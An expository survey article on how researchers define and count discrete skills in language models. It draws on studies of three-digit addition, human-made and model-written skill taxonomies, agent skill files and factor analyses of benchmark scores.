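# What counts as a discrete skill in a language model

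## Why skills are hard to count

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. What it learns sits in its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Researchers usually describe what such a model can do as a set of skills (translating French, writing a loop in Python, adding two numbers), and a good many claims about models rest on counting these skills: how many a model has, when in training each of them appeared, whether the model can combine two of them in a task that is new to it. Any such count needs a skill inventory, which is a list of skills with a rule for deciding which tasks or texts use which skill. Researchers have not agreed on one. Nor do they agree on what makes something one skill and not two, or half of one. (Builders of AI agents also use the word "skill" for a file of instructions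 that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Files of this kind, which *SkVM* (2026) describes, leave the model's weights as they were and are a different matter.)

Skills are hard to count even in an ability as simple as three-digit addition. Suppose a model correctly completes 347 + 415 with 762. The simplest count is one skill, addition. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a small model on three-digit sums and listed one skill for each of the answer's four possible digits, plus carrying. One could also count two skills, adding without a carry, as in 347 + 231, and adding with one. Or one could say that the model doesn't add at all but has memorised a table of facts, with 810,000 rows if there is one for every ordered pair of numbers from 100 to 999.

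All of these inventories fit the answer 762. They fit a wrong answer just as well. Say the model had given 752, which is what comes out if one forgets the carry:

| Inventory | Number of skills | Explanation of the answer 752 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 | The model has the skill but is unreliable at it |
| One skill per digit of the answer | 4 | The tens-digit skill is weak |
| Adding without and with a carry | 2 | The model lacks the skill of adding with a carry |
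| Table of memorised sums | none, or 810,000 | The row for 347 + 415 is missing or wrong |

Testing the model on more sums would help to choose between these inventories. If it failed on every sum with a carry and on no others, the two-skill inventory would look much the best. But if it got every sum right, its answers would be consistent with one skill, two skills, four skills, or a complete table of sums.

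Inventories also differ in how finely they divide ability. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) sorts three-digit sums into five groups by their pattern of carries and four-digit sums into thirteen, so by this count, adding longer numbers involves new skills. For the same school maths problem, *STaD* (2026) labels most steps "sequential quantity tracking" when it uses an inventory of five skills, but labels some steps "basic arithmetic operations" when it uses an inventory of twenty.

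Memorising a table of sums may look unlike the other ways of adding, and for long numbers it is. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) points out that there are ten billion different five-digit sums but only roughly ten million weights in the paper's models, so a model that gets nearly all of them right must be computing. This argument is weak for three-digit sums, because a model of that size is not obviously too small to store them all. A table also need not hold whole sums. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature (a pattern of internal activity that responds to one recognisable property) in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it pushes the model towards an answer ending in 5. A hundred such entries cover every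 pair of final digits. Children learn such a table too, and we still say they can add. So "memorised facts" and "addition" may be the same ability described at different levels of detail.

### How models learn, and how researchers measure it

The way a model splits text into tokens, the chunks of a few characters that it reads and writes, affects the count of its skills. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, note that "347" is one token for Llama 3 and three for Gemma 2. A four-skill inventory suits Gemma 2, which writes its answer digit by digit, but Llama 3 has to produce a whole three-digit answer at once. Tokens also affect arithmetic in much larger models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add two numbers of one to a hundred digits. GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, did markedly better when the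 length of the numbers was a multiple of three.

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next, usually the negative logarithm of that probability. Measured in bits, the loss is 1 for a token given a probability of one half, about 10 for a token given one in a thousand, and zero for a token the model was sure of. People normally report the mean loss over all the tokens in a corpus, or body of text, but this is a poor guide to any particular skill. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss on about ten million tokens and found that losses near zero were by far the most common, while tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits made up most of the mean. If a model learned to add three-digit numbers, its mean loss on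 ordinary text would hardly change, because ordinary text contains so few sums.

Training lowers the loss by changing the weights a little at a time. The gradient for an example is the direction of weight change that raises its loss fastest, together with how steeply the loss rises, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and can track the loss on one token or a whole corpus across them. Kangaslahti and colleagues, for instance, measured the loss every 20 steps of a 10,000-step run. The resulting curve for the whole corpus is mostly smooth, but this is weak evidence that learning is smooth, because if a model learns many skills suddenly at different times, the drops in loss average out to a gentle slope.

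Something similar holds across models of different sizes. A scaling law is a formula, usually a power law, for how loss falls as model size, data or training grows. In the simplest version, the mean loss is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of weights. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for six models from the Pythia family, which share a design but differ in size, so doubling the weights lowers the mean loss by a little under 6 per cent. This decline is steady, whereas emergence is the appearance of an ability at some scale or point in training after it was absent or near chance. Researchers dispute how much of this suddenness comes from the models and how much from the way people measure them.

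### Having an ability, and its being one skill

Philosophers have worked much more on whether a model has a skill, such as adding, than on whether that skill is one skill or several. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Trying in this sense doesn't imply a will. A model counts as trying to add when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. To check this, they propose changing the question. The output should change when something that matters to the sum changes, such as 23 becoming 24, but not when the question is reworded with the same numbers. In their example, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer, 57, is correct, but it isn't evidence of addition because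 the model would give the same answer to 24 + 34.

On this account, an evaluator asks a model many questions under several sets of conditions (different prompts, different ways of picking the next token), discards the answers that fail the check, and sees whether the remaining answers are reliably right under at least one set of conditions. This procedure catches a model that recites answers from its training data, since recitation fails on questions the data did not contain. It also distinguishes competence from performance, since a badly chosen prompt can make a model fail at something it is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts both the definition and this distinction.

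The count also depends on how we name abilities. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew longer, so the claim that a model "can add" may be true at three digits and false at eighty. "Add two integers", "give the units digit of a sum" and "add where there is no carry" are all legitimate names for abilities, and a model that adds reliably has all three, but nobody would conclude that it has three skills. Harding and Sharadin accept that a purely behavioural check cannot distinguish two capabilities that match in behaviour under all conditions, and they suggest looking inside the model in such cases. How to do so is unsettled. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists among its open questions whether anyone can formalise the statement that a model uses the same capability on two tasks.

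### Five tests of a discrete skill

Several kinds of evidence could still help in counting skills. It seems reasonable to expect five properties of a discrete skill, each of which can serve as a test: reuse across tasks, dissociation from other skills, all-or-none acquisition, separability inside the network, and stability across methods and models.

The most intuitive test of a skill is whether it is reused in more than one task. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 passes. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in plain sums, in working out the year of a citation and in filling in a spreadsheet. Anthropic also reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Working out the units digit does worse on this test if it is taken to be a single skill used in both addition and subtraction. For each operation,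 Baeumel and colleagues identified the hundred neurons (the network's small computing units) in each layer of Llama 3 8B that best distinguished one units-digit problem from another. On average, only 19 per cent of these neurons were the same for both operations.

Two abilities dissociate if a model can lose one and keep the other. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of language models' weights that they associate with memorised text. Arithmetic got worse while logical reasoning held up, so those two dissociate. Recall of facts also got worse, so this edit does not separate it from arithmetic. This gives some support to the table-of-facts inventory, but not much, because a different edit might harm one and spare the other.

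The clearest cases of skills being learned all at once come from toy tasks. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on sparse parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s at a few hidden positions in a string of bits is odd or even. They mixed 500 versions of the task, each with its own hidden positions, and on each version the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. On most tokens of natural text, however, the loss improved at several model sizes, with no single point at which the model went from failing to succeeding.

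Carrying does not look all-or-none either, at least in models that have finished training. Bie and colleagues found that slips on borderline carries, where a column adds up to 9 or 10, together with misaligned digits, account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying errors look largely independent of one another. If a model slips on each borderline carry with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n, and it makes little sense to ask whether such a model has learned to carry or not. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a mechanism. They define a "carry potential" for each column as the sum of the digits one place to the right divided by 10, plus the sum two places to the right divided by 100, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part.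 In 347 + 415, the potential at the tens column is 12/10 = 1.2, so the carry is 1; at the hundreds column it is 5/10 + 12/100 = 0.62, so there is none. When the model Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers, its internal states varied smoothly with this quantity, and its mistakes fell mainly in the gaps between one digit and the next. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model estimates the potential with some noise and then rounds it. They studied a finished model, so their results are not direct evidence of how it learned to carry, but a noisy estimate can improve gradually.

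A skill is separable if one can alter the part of the network responsible for it without disturbing other abilities. Baeumel and colleagues found groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one example, while the model worked on 347 + 231, they replaced the activity of the units group with its activity on 261 + 512. The model answered 573 instead of 578, taking its units digit from the other sum. Such swaps produced the intended hybrid answer in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds, so the separation is real but far from perfect. When the units activity came from a sum with a carry, the units digit changed but the tens digit mostly did not go up by one, so carrying seemed to happen elsewhere in the network. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that small classifiers trained on a model's internal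 activity can identify the carry in three-digit sums almost perfectly by the nineteenth layer.

Addition and subtraction fail the separability test in the small models of Quirke and colleagues, who copied the weights of a trained addition model into a larger network and then trained that network on both operations. In one such model, 42 of the 48 working parts carried over from the addition model served addition and 40 served subtraction with a positive answer, so at least 34 did both. Yet each skill can surely be reused without the other, since someone can add up a bill without subtracting or work out the change without adding. The reuse test therefore counts two skills where the separability test counts something close to one, and if the sharing were complete, the two tests would contradict each other outright. I see no neutral reason to prefer either. Reuse matters more for predicting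 which tasks a model will manage, and separability for removing an ability without side effects.

The last test is whether the same skill appears again with another method or in another model. Quirke and colleagues have the best evidence of this. They found the same sub-tasks in all 27 of their accurate models that add: take the sum of each column without its carry, mark the column as certain to carry, certain not to, or undecided because it adds up to 9, and then settle the undecided columns from the columns to the right. The part of the network that did each sub-task varied from model to model. Carrying is less stable across methods. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a standard clustering algorithm sorted 5,598 pieces of written-out addition into eleven groups, but none cleanly isolated the step of applying a carry, so the researchers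 had to pick out the 195 examples with their own rule. Kangaslahti and colleagues also missed carrying when they grouped sums by their plain loss curves, and found it only after splitting those curves into components.

### Five ways to draw up an inventory

People can name the skills themselves, as *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) does with 14 domains and a list of subskills under each. They can also treat skills as latent factors, which are unobserved variables inferred from how scores on many tests rise and fall together across models. A third approach links each text to the skills a reader needs to understand it, forming a two-sided network called a skill graph. Michaud and colleagues propose in their quanta hypothesis that knowledge and skill come in indivisible pieces, or quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Finally, researchers can use information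 from training to define skills, by grouping pieces of text with similar gradients or loss curves.

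## Skills named by people and by language models

The oldest way to draw up a skill inventory is to have people who know the subject write one. Teachers do this when they divide a mathematics course into units, and public employment services do it when they list what a job requires. Researchers who evaluate language models do the same, and some now have a language model name the skills instead. In both cases the names come from reading the tasks or from human psychology, not from the behaviour of the model under test, so they may not fit that model.

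### Taxonomies from the study of the human mind

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, by a team at Fudan University, is a recent example of an expert taxonomy. The team collected abilities that recur in standard textbooks and handbooks of cognitive psychology and neuroscience, such as attention, memory and reasoning. Ten research assistants then searched the past fifty years of literature for theories and tests of these abilities. The team kept, merged or dropped candidates according to how distinct they were, how much they mattered for language models and what role they played. It dropped fine motor control because nothing in a language model's behaviour corresponds to it. It split language into two domains, one for the meaning of words and sentences and one for meaning that depends on context, such as a request phrased as a hint. The resulting taxonomy has 14 domains and 91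 subskills. Finally, the team reworded the definitions so that annotators could apply them to a model's visible behaviour, and wrote rules against false matches. For example, a paper about the component that engineers call attention, which most language models have, does not count as a paper about the ability to attend.

The 14 domains fall into three layers. The primitive layer contains perception, attention and memory. The constructed layer above it contains the two language domains, reasoning, emotion, and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. The integrative layer contains planning and decision-making, creativity, social reasoning, cultural competence, moral reasoning, and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking.

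The team based this order on two criteria. The first is human development. Infants can already attend and remember, whereas strategic planning keeps improving into early adulthood. The second is functional support, where ability A supports ability B if doing B typically draws on representations or operations that belong to A. Following a long passage requires remembering how it began, so memory supports language. Judging an action often requires considering what the person intended, so theory of mind supports moral reasoning. When the two criteria suggested different layers, the team gave more weight to functional support.

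The Fudan team says that nobody has validated these dependencies in language models. That would take experiments in which researchers improve a lower ability and see whether the higher one improves too. There is some reason to doubt that it always would. The team's motivation for the project is what it calls "ability inversion", the tendency of language models to do well on tasks that people find advanced while doing badly on elementary ones such as counting. If models learn in such a different order, the order in which children develop is a weak guide to which abilities depend on which in a model. The layers could still be right, since a model might plan by drawing on an unreliable memory, but ability inversion removes much of the reason to expect them.

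To apply the taxonomy, the team screened 31,505 papers from four AI conferences between 2023 and 2025 and labelled the 15,934 that dealt with language models. Three language models annotated every paper independently, and a fourth settled the 8,583 cases in which they disagreed too much. Two cognitive scientists also annotated a sample of 50 papers. Their agreement on domains was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for such abstract categories, but it covers only the 14 domains, not the 91 subskills.

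These labels record what researchers study, not what models can do, but they give slight evidence about whether the subskills are distinct. In 10 of the 14 domains, the most common subskill appeared in at least 90 per cent of the papers that directly studied the domain. "Feature extraction & pattern recognition" appeared in 99.2 per cent of the papers on perception, and "moral judgment" in all 100 papers on moral reasoning. The Fudan team concludes that research attention is narrow. But some labels may be so broad that almost any paper in the domain fits them. If so, the list of 91 subskills adds less to the list of 14 domains than it seems to.

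The domains also overlap, as the team acknowledges. Of the 114 papers that directly studied theory of mind, 62 also directly studied social reasoning, about 31 times as many as expected if the two labels were independent. This is hard to avoid given the definitions, because "perspective taking" is a subskill of theory of mind and "other-perspective inference" is a subskill of social reasoning. Logic also appears in two domains, with understanding entailment and contradiction under language, and drawing conclusions that follow necessarily from premises under reasoning. If a model reads that all the shops in a town close on Sundays and concludes that the bakery there will be closed on Sunday, one annotator could reasonably credit it with one of these subskills and another with both.

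Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, drew on much the same sciences and divided the mind differently. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which cover planning and self-control. Problem solving and social cognition are composite, because they apply several basic faculties together. The plan is to test an AI system on each faculty and compare its scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Several abilities land in quite different places in the two schemes:

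| Ability | *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Top layer | Basic faculty |
| Planning | Top layer | Part of executive functions, a basic faculty |
| Theory of mind | Middle layer | Part of social cognition, a composite faculty |
| Working memory | Part of memory, in the bottom layer | Part of executive functions |
| Creativity | Domain in the top layer | No faculty of its own |
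| Arithmetic | No entry | Part of reasoning, a basic faculty |

The two frameworks order metacognition and theory of mind in opposite ways. The Fudan team treats metacognition as building on simpler abilities and puts theory of mind below it, while Burnell and colleagues treat metacognition as a building block and theory of mind as part of a composite. Neither team claims that its levels describe which abilities depend on which; if they did, at most one of these arrangements could be right. Burnell and colleagues present their framework as a practical starting point for evaluation, not "*the* definitive account", and expect AI systems to develop abilities that do not map neatly onto it.

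Three-digit addition fits awkwardly into both taxonomies. Burnell and colleagues file it under mathematical reasoning, which covers all calculation from basic arithmetic to algebra. But they also mention intermediate calculations in their definition of working memory, so carrying a 1 might count there too. In the Fudan taxonomy, adding 347 and 415 could be deductive reasoning, procedural memory (the capacity to perform learned routines), or both. It is also unclear whether addition always counts as reasoning. Burnell and colleagues define their faculties by what a system can accomplish, however it does so, but they also say that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning. A model that looks up 762 in a memorised table accomplishes the same thing as one that calculates it, so we have to know how each model got the answer to decide whether both are reasoning.

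### Labels written by a language model

Experts are slow, and their categories are often too coarse to show where a particular model goes wrong. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, propose a method that builds a skill inventory for any benchmark, meaning any fixed set of test items, in four steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4o mini by default) reads each item together with its correct solution, and writes a short phrase for the specific skill that the item requires. Its instructions are to leave out the details of the item.
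2. Another model converts each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that places phrases with similar meanings close together.
3. A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, divides the items into groups according to their embeddings. It tries every number of groups from two to ten, and the method keeps the division in which items lie closest to their own group and furthest from the others. It then divides each group in the same way, and stops when no division separates the items well.
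4. GPT-4o mini names the groups from the bottom up, by summarising the names of the smaller groups inside each one.

The result is a tree whose root contains every item, whose branches contain more and more specific skills, and whose leaves are single items. Evaluators can work out any model's accuracy at any point on the tree. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1 per cent of the items on counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1 per cent of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

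To list a model's weaknesses, the method searches the tree from the root down for groups where accuracy is significantly below a user-chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all of the sizeable groups directly inside it are below the threshold too. If a model does badly in algebra overall but well in the arithmetic operations group inside it, the method doesn't report algebra and searches further down, perhaps to abstract algebra. The same tree can therefore give broad weaknesses for one model and narrow ones for another.

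The lists are useful for training. Zeng and colleagues had a language model write new problems aimed at the weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then trained Llama on them. Llama's accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as when it was trained on the same number of problems written from a general description of the benchmark. This is good evidence that the groups reflect real patterns in the model's failures, but weaker evidence that each group is a single skill, because practice on any reasonably coherent set of hard problems might help.

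The tree also depends a good deal on the model that writes the labels. GPT-4o mini describes the skill in the reference solution, so if that solution uses trigonometry, the item goes under trigonometry even for a model that solves it with coordinates. Some benchmarks, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU, come with answers but no worked solutions. For these, Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini's own responses as references and accepted that some might be wrong. The grouping depends on the wording of these labels, not on the tested model's answers. If a benchmark contained three-digit sums and the labeller described all of them as "adding multi-digit integers", they would probably form one group with no meaningful divisions. If it mentioned carrying wherever the solution did, they might well form two.

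Because each item belongs to a single branch, the tree also cannot represent a skill that several kinds of item share. A geometry problem that ends with a long sum goes under geometry, along with its arithmetic, while the same arithmetic in a probability problem goes under another branch.

A label can also mislead readers about what a group measures. Zeng and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In a group called "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts", the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The group contained many toxic requests, and voters had tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Zeng and colleagues reasonably attribute these rankings to the voting, but a reader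 who saw only the group's name would have concluded that GPT-4 was bad at ethical communication.

Zeng and colleagues also tested EvalTree on fake results they generated for an imaginary model with ten hand-picked weaknesses. EvalTree recovered the weaknesses better than two earlier methods for most list lengths. But they again used a language model to decide which items tested which weakness. The experiment shows that EvalTree can recover categories of the kind a language model recognises, but not whether a real model's failures fall into such categories.

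### How well models reproduce experts' divisions

It would matter less whether experts or language models named skills if both divided them in the same way. In *Automated Skill Decomposition Meets Expert Ontologies*, Le and Abel (2025) tested this on workplace skills. They used an ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts and the relations between them, with 14,580 entries. It combines the European Union's ESCO classification with ROME, the French register of occupations. They took the 288 broad skills that experts had divided into 5 to 12 narrower ones and asked seven language models to divide the same skills.

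Le and Abel scored the answers in two ways. The semantic score pairs each of the model's subskills with one of the experts' and measures how similar the two phrases are in meaning. It then combines precision (how much of the model's list matches) with recall (how much of the experts' list the model covers). The stricter, hierarchy-aware score matches each subskill to the closest entry in the catalogue, provided their similarity is at least 0.78. The subskill gets full credit if that entry is one of the experts' own subdivisions, half credit if it lies deeper inside one of them, and nothing otherwise. In Le and Abel's illustration, the experts divide data analysis into five skills, including statistical modelling and data visualisation. A model gets full credit for listing data visualisation, half credit for machine learning modelling, which falls under statistical modelling, and nothing for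 Python scripting.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' semantic scores ranged from about 0.39 to 0.49, and their hierarchy-aware scores from about 0.04 to 0.14. Showing a model two or three examples of how experts had divided other skills improved the hierarchy-aware score for five of the seven models, but the best result was still only 0.14. The models' lists therefore covered roughly the right subject but rarely divided it as the experts had.

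The models may not be the only reason for the low score. The 0.78 threshold is demanding for short phrases, and a sensible subskill can earn nothing because it is worded differently. Expert catalogues are also uneven. Among entries with any subdivisions, half have at most two and one has 270, and Le and Abel note that such catalogues often mix levels of detail. It is hard to say how bad 0.14 is without a score for a second group of experts dividing the same skills. Still, this evidence does not support treating an inventory written by a language model as interchangeable with one written by specialists.

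### Experts' labels against students' answers

Education researchers faced this problem long before language model researchers did. A tutoring program needs a record of which exercises practise the same skill, so that it can decide when a student is ready to move on to another. Normally, experts label the exercises. Lindsey, Khajah and Mozer (2014), in *Automatic Discovery of Cognitive Skills to Improve the Prediction of Student Learning*, inferred the labels from students' performance instead. Their method assigns each exercise a hidden skill so that a student's expected accuracy on a series of exercises with the same skill rises steadily with practice. In effect, two exercises share a skill if practising one helps with the other.

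The method can also use the experts' labels. Its starting assumption is a version of the Chinese restaurant process, in which each exercise either joins an existing group or starts a new one, so nobody has to fix the number of skills in advance. Lindsey, Khajah and Mozer weighted this process towards groups that agreed with the experts. They tested the method on data from five tutoring systems, for students from middle school to college.

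In three of the five datasets, the inferred skills predicted students' performance significantly better than the experts' labels did. More surprisingly, the method predicted almost as well without the experts' labels as with them. The comparison somewhat favours the inferred skills, because the method chose them to fit students' answers and the experts had other aims. An expert's label may still help a teacher decide what to explain. But the experts knew these subjects and how people learn them, and their labels still added little to predictions made from the answers alone. There seems less reason to trust experts' intuitions about language models, which learn in a way that no expert has experienced.

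If two tasks share a skill when practice on one improves the other, researchers could look for shared skills in a model by training it on some items and measuring which others improve. Zeng and colleagues' experiment with new training problems comes close, but they measured improvement on MATH as a whole rather than on individual items.

### Skills that are files

Skills are easy to count when they are the instruction files mentioned in the previous section, which agents load. Agents are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and code interpreters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent skill as a reusable set of procedures with a bounded scope. Each skill has three parts: a main document of instructions, supporting resources such as templates or scripts, and conditions for when the agent should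 use it. A skill for repairing code might tell the agent to read the error logs, locate the bug, propose a fix and run the tests again. A tool lets the agent do something, such as run a program, and a skill explains when and how to do it. The largest of the five platforms the survey lists holds more than 700,000 skills.

These skills are discrete by design. An agent either has a file or lacks it, and its user can delete one without affecting the rest or copy it to another agent. But only convention determines what counts as one skill. The definition requires a bounded scope without specifying how wide, so a developer can merge two files into one and halve the count without changing what the agent can do.

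Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, measured how much the files matter on 30 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies agents with files written by experts and checks the results automatically. The tasks came with 88 files in total. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash each attempted every task five times in each of six conditions. One condition had no files, one had the original files, and the other four had rewritten versions: general principles, a procedure with decision points, the same procedure with one worked example, and a detailed checklist.

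| Condition | GPT-5.5, tasks passed | DeepSeek V4-Flash, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original file | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| General principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Procedure, no example | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| Procedure, one example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Detailed checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Access to some version of the files raised success rates by 18 to 36 percentage points. How the files were written mattered far less. Compared with general principles, the checklist raised GPT-5.5's success rate by 0.7 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 6.7, and a worked example added about one point for either model. None of these differences between versions was statistically distinguishable from zero. With only 30 tasks, Xu and Wu could not reliably detect differences smaller than roughly 8 to 16 points, so such effects may exist.

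"Granularity" in the study's title means how abstractly the files are written. Every version had the same 88 files, with content kept as similar as possible, so the study did not test whether dividing the same knowledge into more or fewer files works better. The closest evidence is an earlier SkillsBench result, which Xu and Wu cite, that focused skills with two or three modules worked better than comprehensive documentation. This suggests that dividing knowledge makes some difference, at least when the alternative is one exhaustive manual.

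The files also don't supply everything an agent needs. Even with the original files, GPT-5.5 failed about a third of the time and DeepSeek about half. Both models had to read the instructions, follow them and recover from mistakes. These abilities are in the weights, and the files don't list them.

### Named skills and the five tests

A name like "deductive reasoning" applies to many tasks, so skills that exist only as names appear to do best on reuse, but the model may do something different in each task. Most people would use one name for working out the units digit of a sum and of a difference, yet Llama 3 8B relies on largely different neurons for the two, as the previous section described.

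The evidence for dissociation comes mostly from studies of people. Burnell and colleagues note that people can lose or keep the ability to learn routines separately from the ability to learn facts. This evidence depends on how brains work, so it is an open question whether the same boundary exists in a language model. Scores on a skill tree provide slightly more evidence about models. GPT-4o mini's 26-point gap between counting and trigonometry is consistent with two skills, but also with one skill and harder trigonometry problems. A second model with the opposite gap would be much stronger evidence for two skills. Factor analysis looks for patterns of this kind by comparing scores across many models.

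Named inventories provide almost no evidence about all-or-none acquisition or separability inside the network. Neither expert taxonomy tracks a model through training, and Burnell and colleagues deliberately take no position on mechanisms. The inventories look worst on stability. Two teams that consulted the same sciences in the same year disagreed about which abilities are basic, and language models rarely divided workplace skills where experts had. The kappa of 0.70 for the Fudan taxonomy shows only that two people can apply the same list consistently; other people might still have written a quite different list.

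Defenders of these inventories can reply that a taxonomy only needs to be useful. The Fudan team describes its domains as units of analysis for evaluation, and a library's subject headings help readers find books without corresponding to anything inside the books. This reply is fair for many purposes. Even if its categories overlap, an inventory can show that a benchmark never tests theory of mind, or help a developer choose which problems to add to the training data. The improvement in Llama's accuracy on MATH is the strongest evidence for this view.

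An inventory can still fail to be useful, as the experts' labels did in 2014 when they added so little to predictions of students' answers. Usefulness also depends on the purpose. A coarse list may be better for comparing an AI system with people and a fine one for choosing training data, and the two will give different numbers of skills for the same model. The difference does no harm if the number is only a convenience, but when a claim about a model depends on the count, the choice of list can determine whether the claim is true.

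## Skills as factors behind benchmark scores

A list of skills written in advance depends on who writes it. Factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed in the early twentieth century to study human intelligence, starts from test scores instead. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the method attributes this to a latent factor, an unobserved ability that both tests require. The number of factors then looks like a count of skills, obtained without anyone naming them first. Since 2023, several teams have applied the method to language models and found between one and eight factors.

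### From a table of scores to factors

The analyst begins with a table of scores that has one row for each model and one column for each test, such as arithmetic or reading. The analyst rescales each column so that its mean is 0 and its variance, a measure of how much the models differ, is 1. The analyst then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

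The method assumes that a few factors lie behind every score:

score on a test = (loading on factor 1 × model's level of factor 1) + (loading on factor 2 × model's level of factor 2) + … + remainder

A loading measures how strongly a test depends on a factor. The remainder covers whatever is specific to one test, such as an awkward answer format. Suppose the arithmetic test has loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 on two unrelated factors, and the reading test has loadings of 0.2 and 0.8. The correlation between the tests should be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The factors explain 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 of the variance in each test. In practice the analyst knows only the scores, and software searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the correlations.

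Principal component analysis (PCA) is closely related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, PCA does not separate out the variance unique to each test, so that variance ends up in the components. The percentages of variance explained by the two methods are therefore not comparable. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) scored 83 models on eight tests in Danish. The first principal component explained 75 per cent of the total variance, while the first factor explained 93 per cent of the variance that the tests shared.

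Adding a factor never makes the fit worse, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. They commonly use one of these:

- **Kaiser's rule:** keep each factor that explains more variance than a single test contributes, which is 1 after rescaling.
- **A variance threshold:** add factors until together they explain a chosen share of the variance, such as 85 per cent.
- **Parallel analysis:** generate random tables of the same size, and keep only the factors that explain more than their counterparts in the random tables.
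- **The Hull method:** look for the best balance between close fit and few factors.

In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst instead decides beforehand which tests belong to which factors, then checks how well this structure fits the data. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the usual standards for fit. The comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1, should be at least 0.90, and the root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA) should be at most 0.10. A fit is excellent if the CFI is at least 0.95 and the RMSEA at most 0.06.

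### Counts from one to eight

The case for a single factor comes from studies in which one dimension explains far more of the variance than any other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis gave one factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance. Every benchmark loaded heavily on it, from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

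Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied PCA to the benchmark scores of 77 pretrained models that had not been instruction-tuned. The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance and the first three about 97 per cent. They interpret these three as general capability, reasoning and programming. *Sloth* (2024) forecasts scores using scaling laws that link a model's size and amount of training data to latent skills that many benchmarks share. Results from one benchmark or family of models therefore help predict scores on another.

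Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a theory of human intelligence to assign 12 tests to four abilities: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. This division did not acceptably fit the scores of 591 models. The structure that did fit had a general factor, on which every test loaded, and a narrower factor that merged subject knowledge with reading and writing. The general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50 per cent in people.

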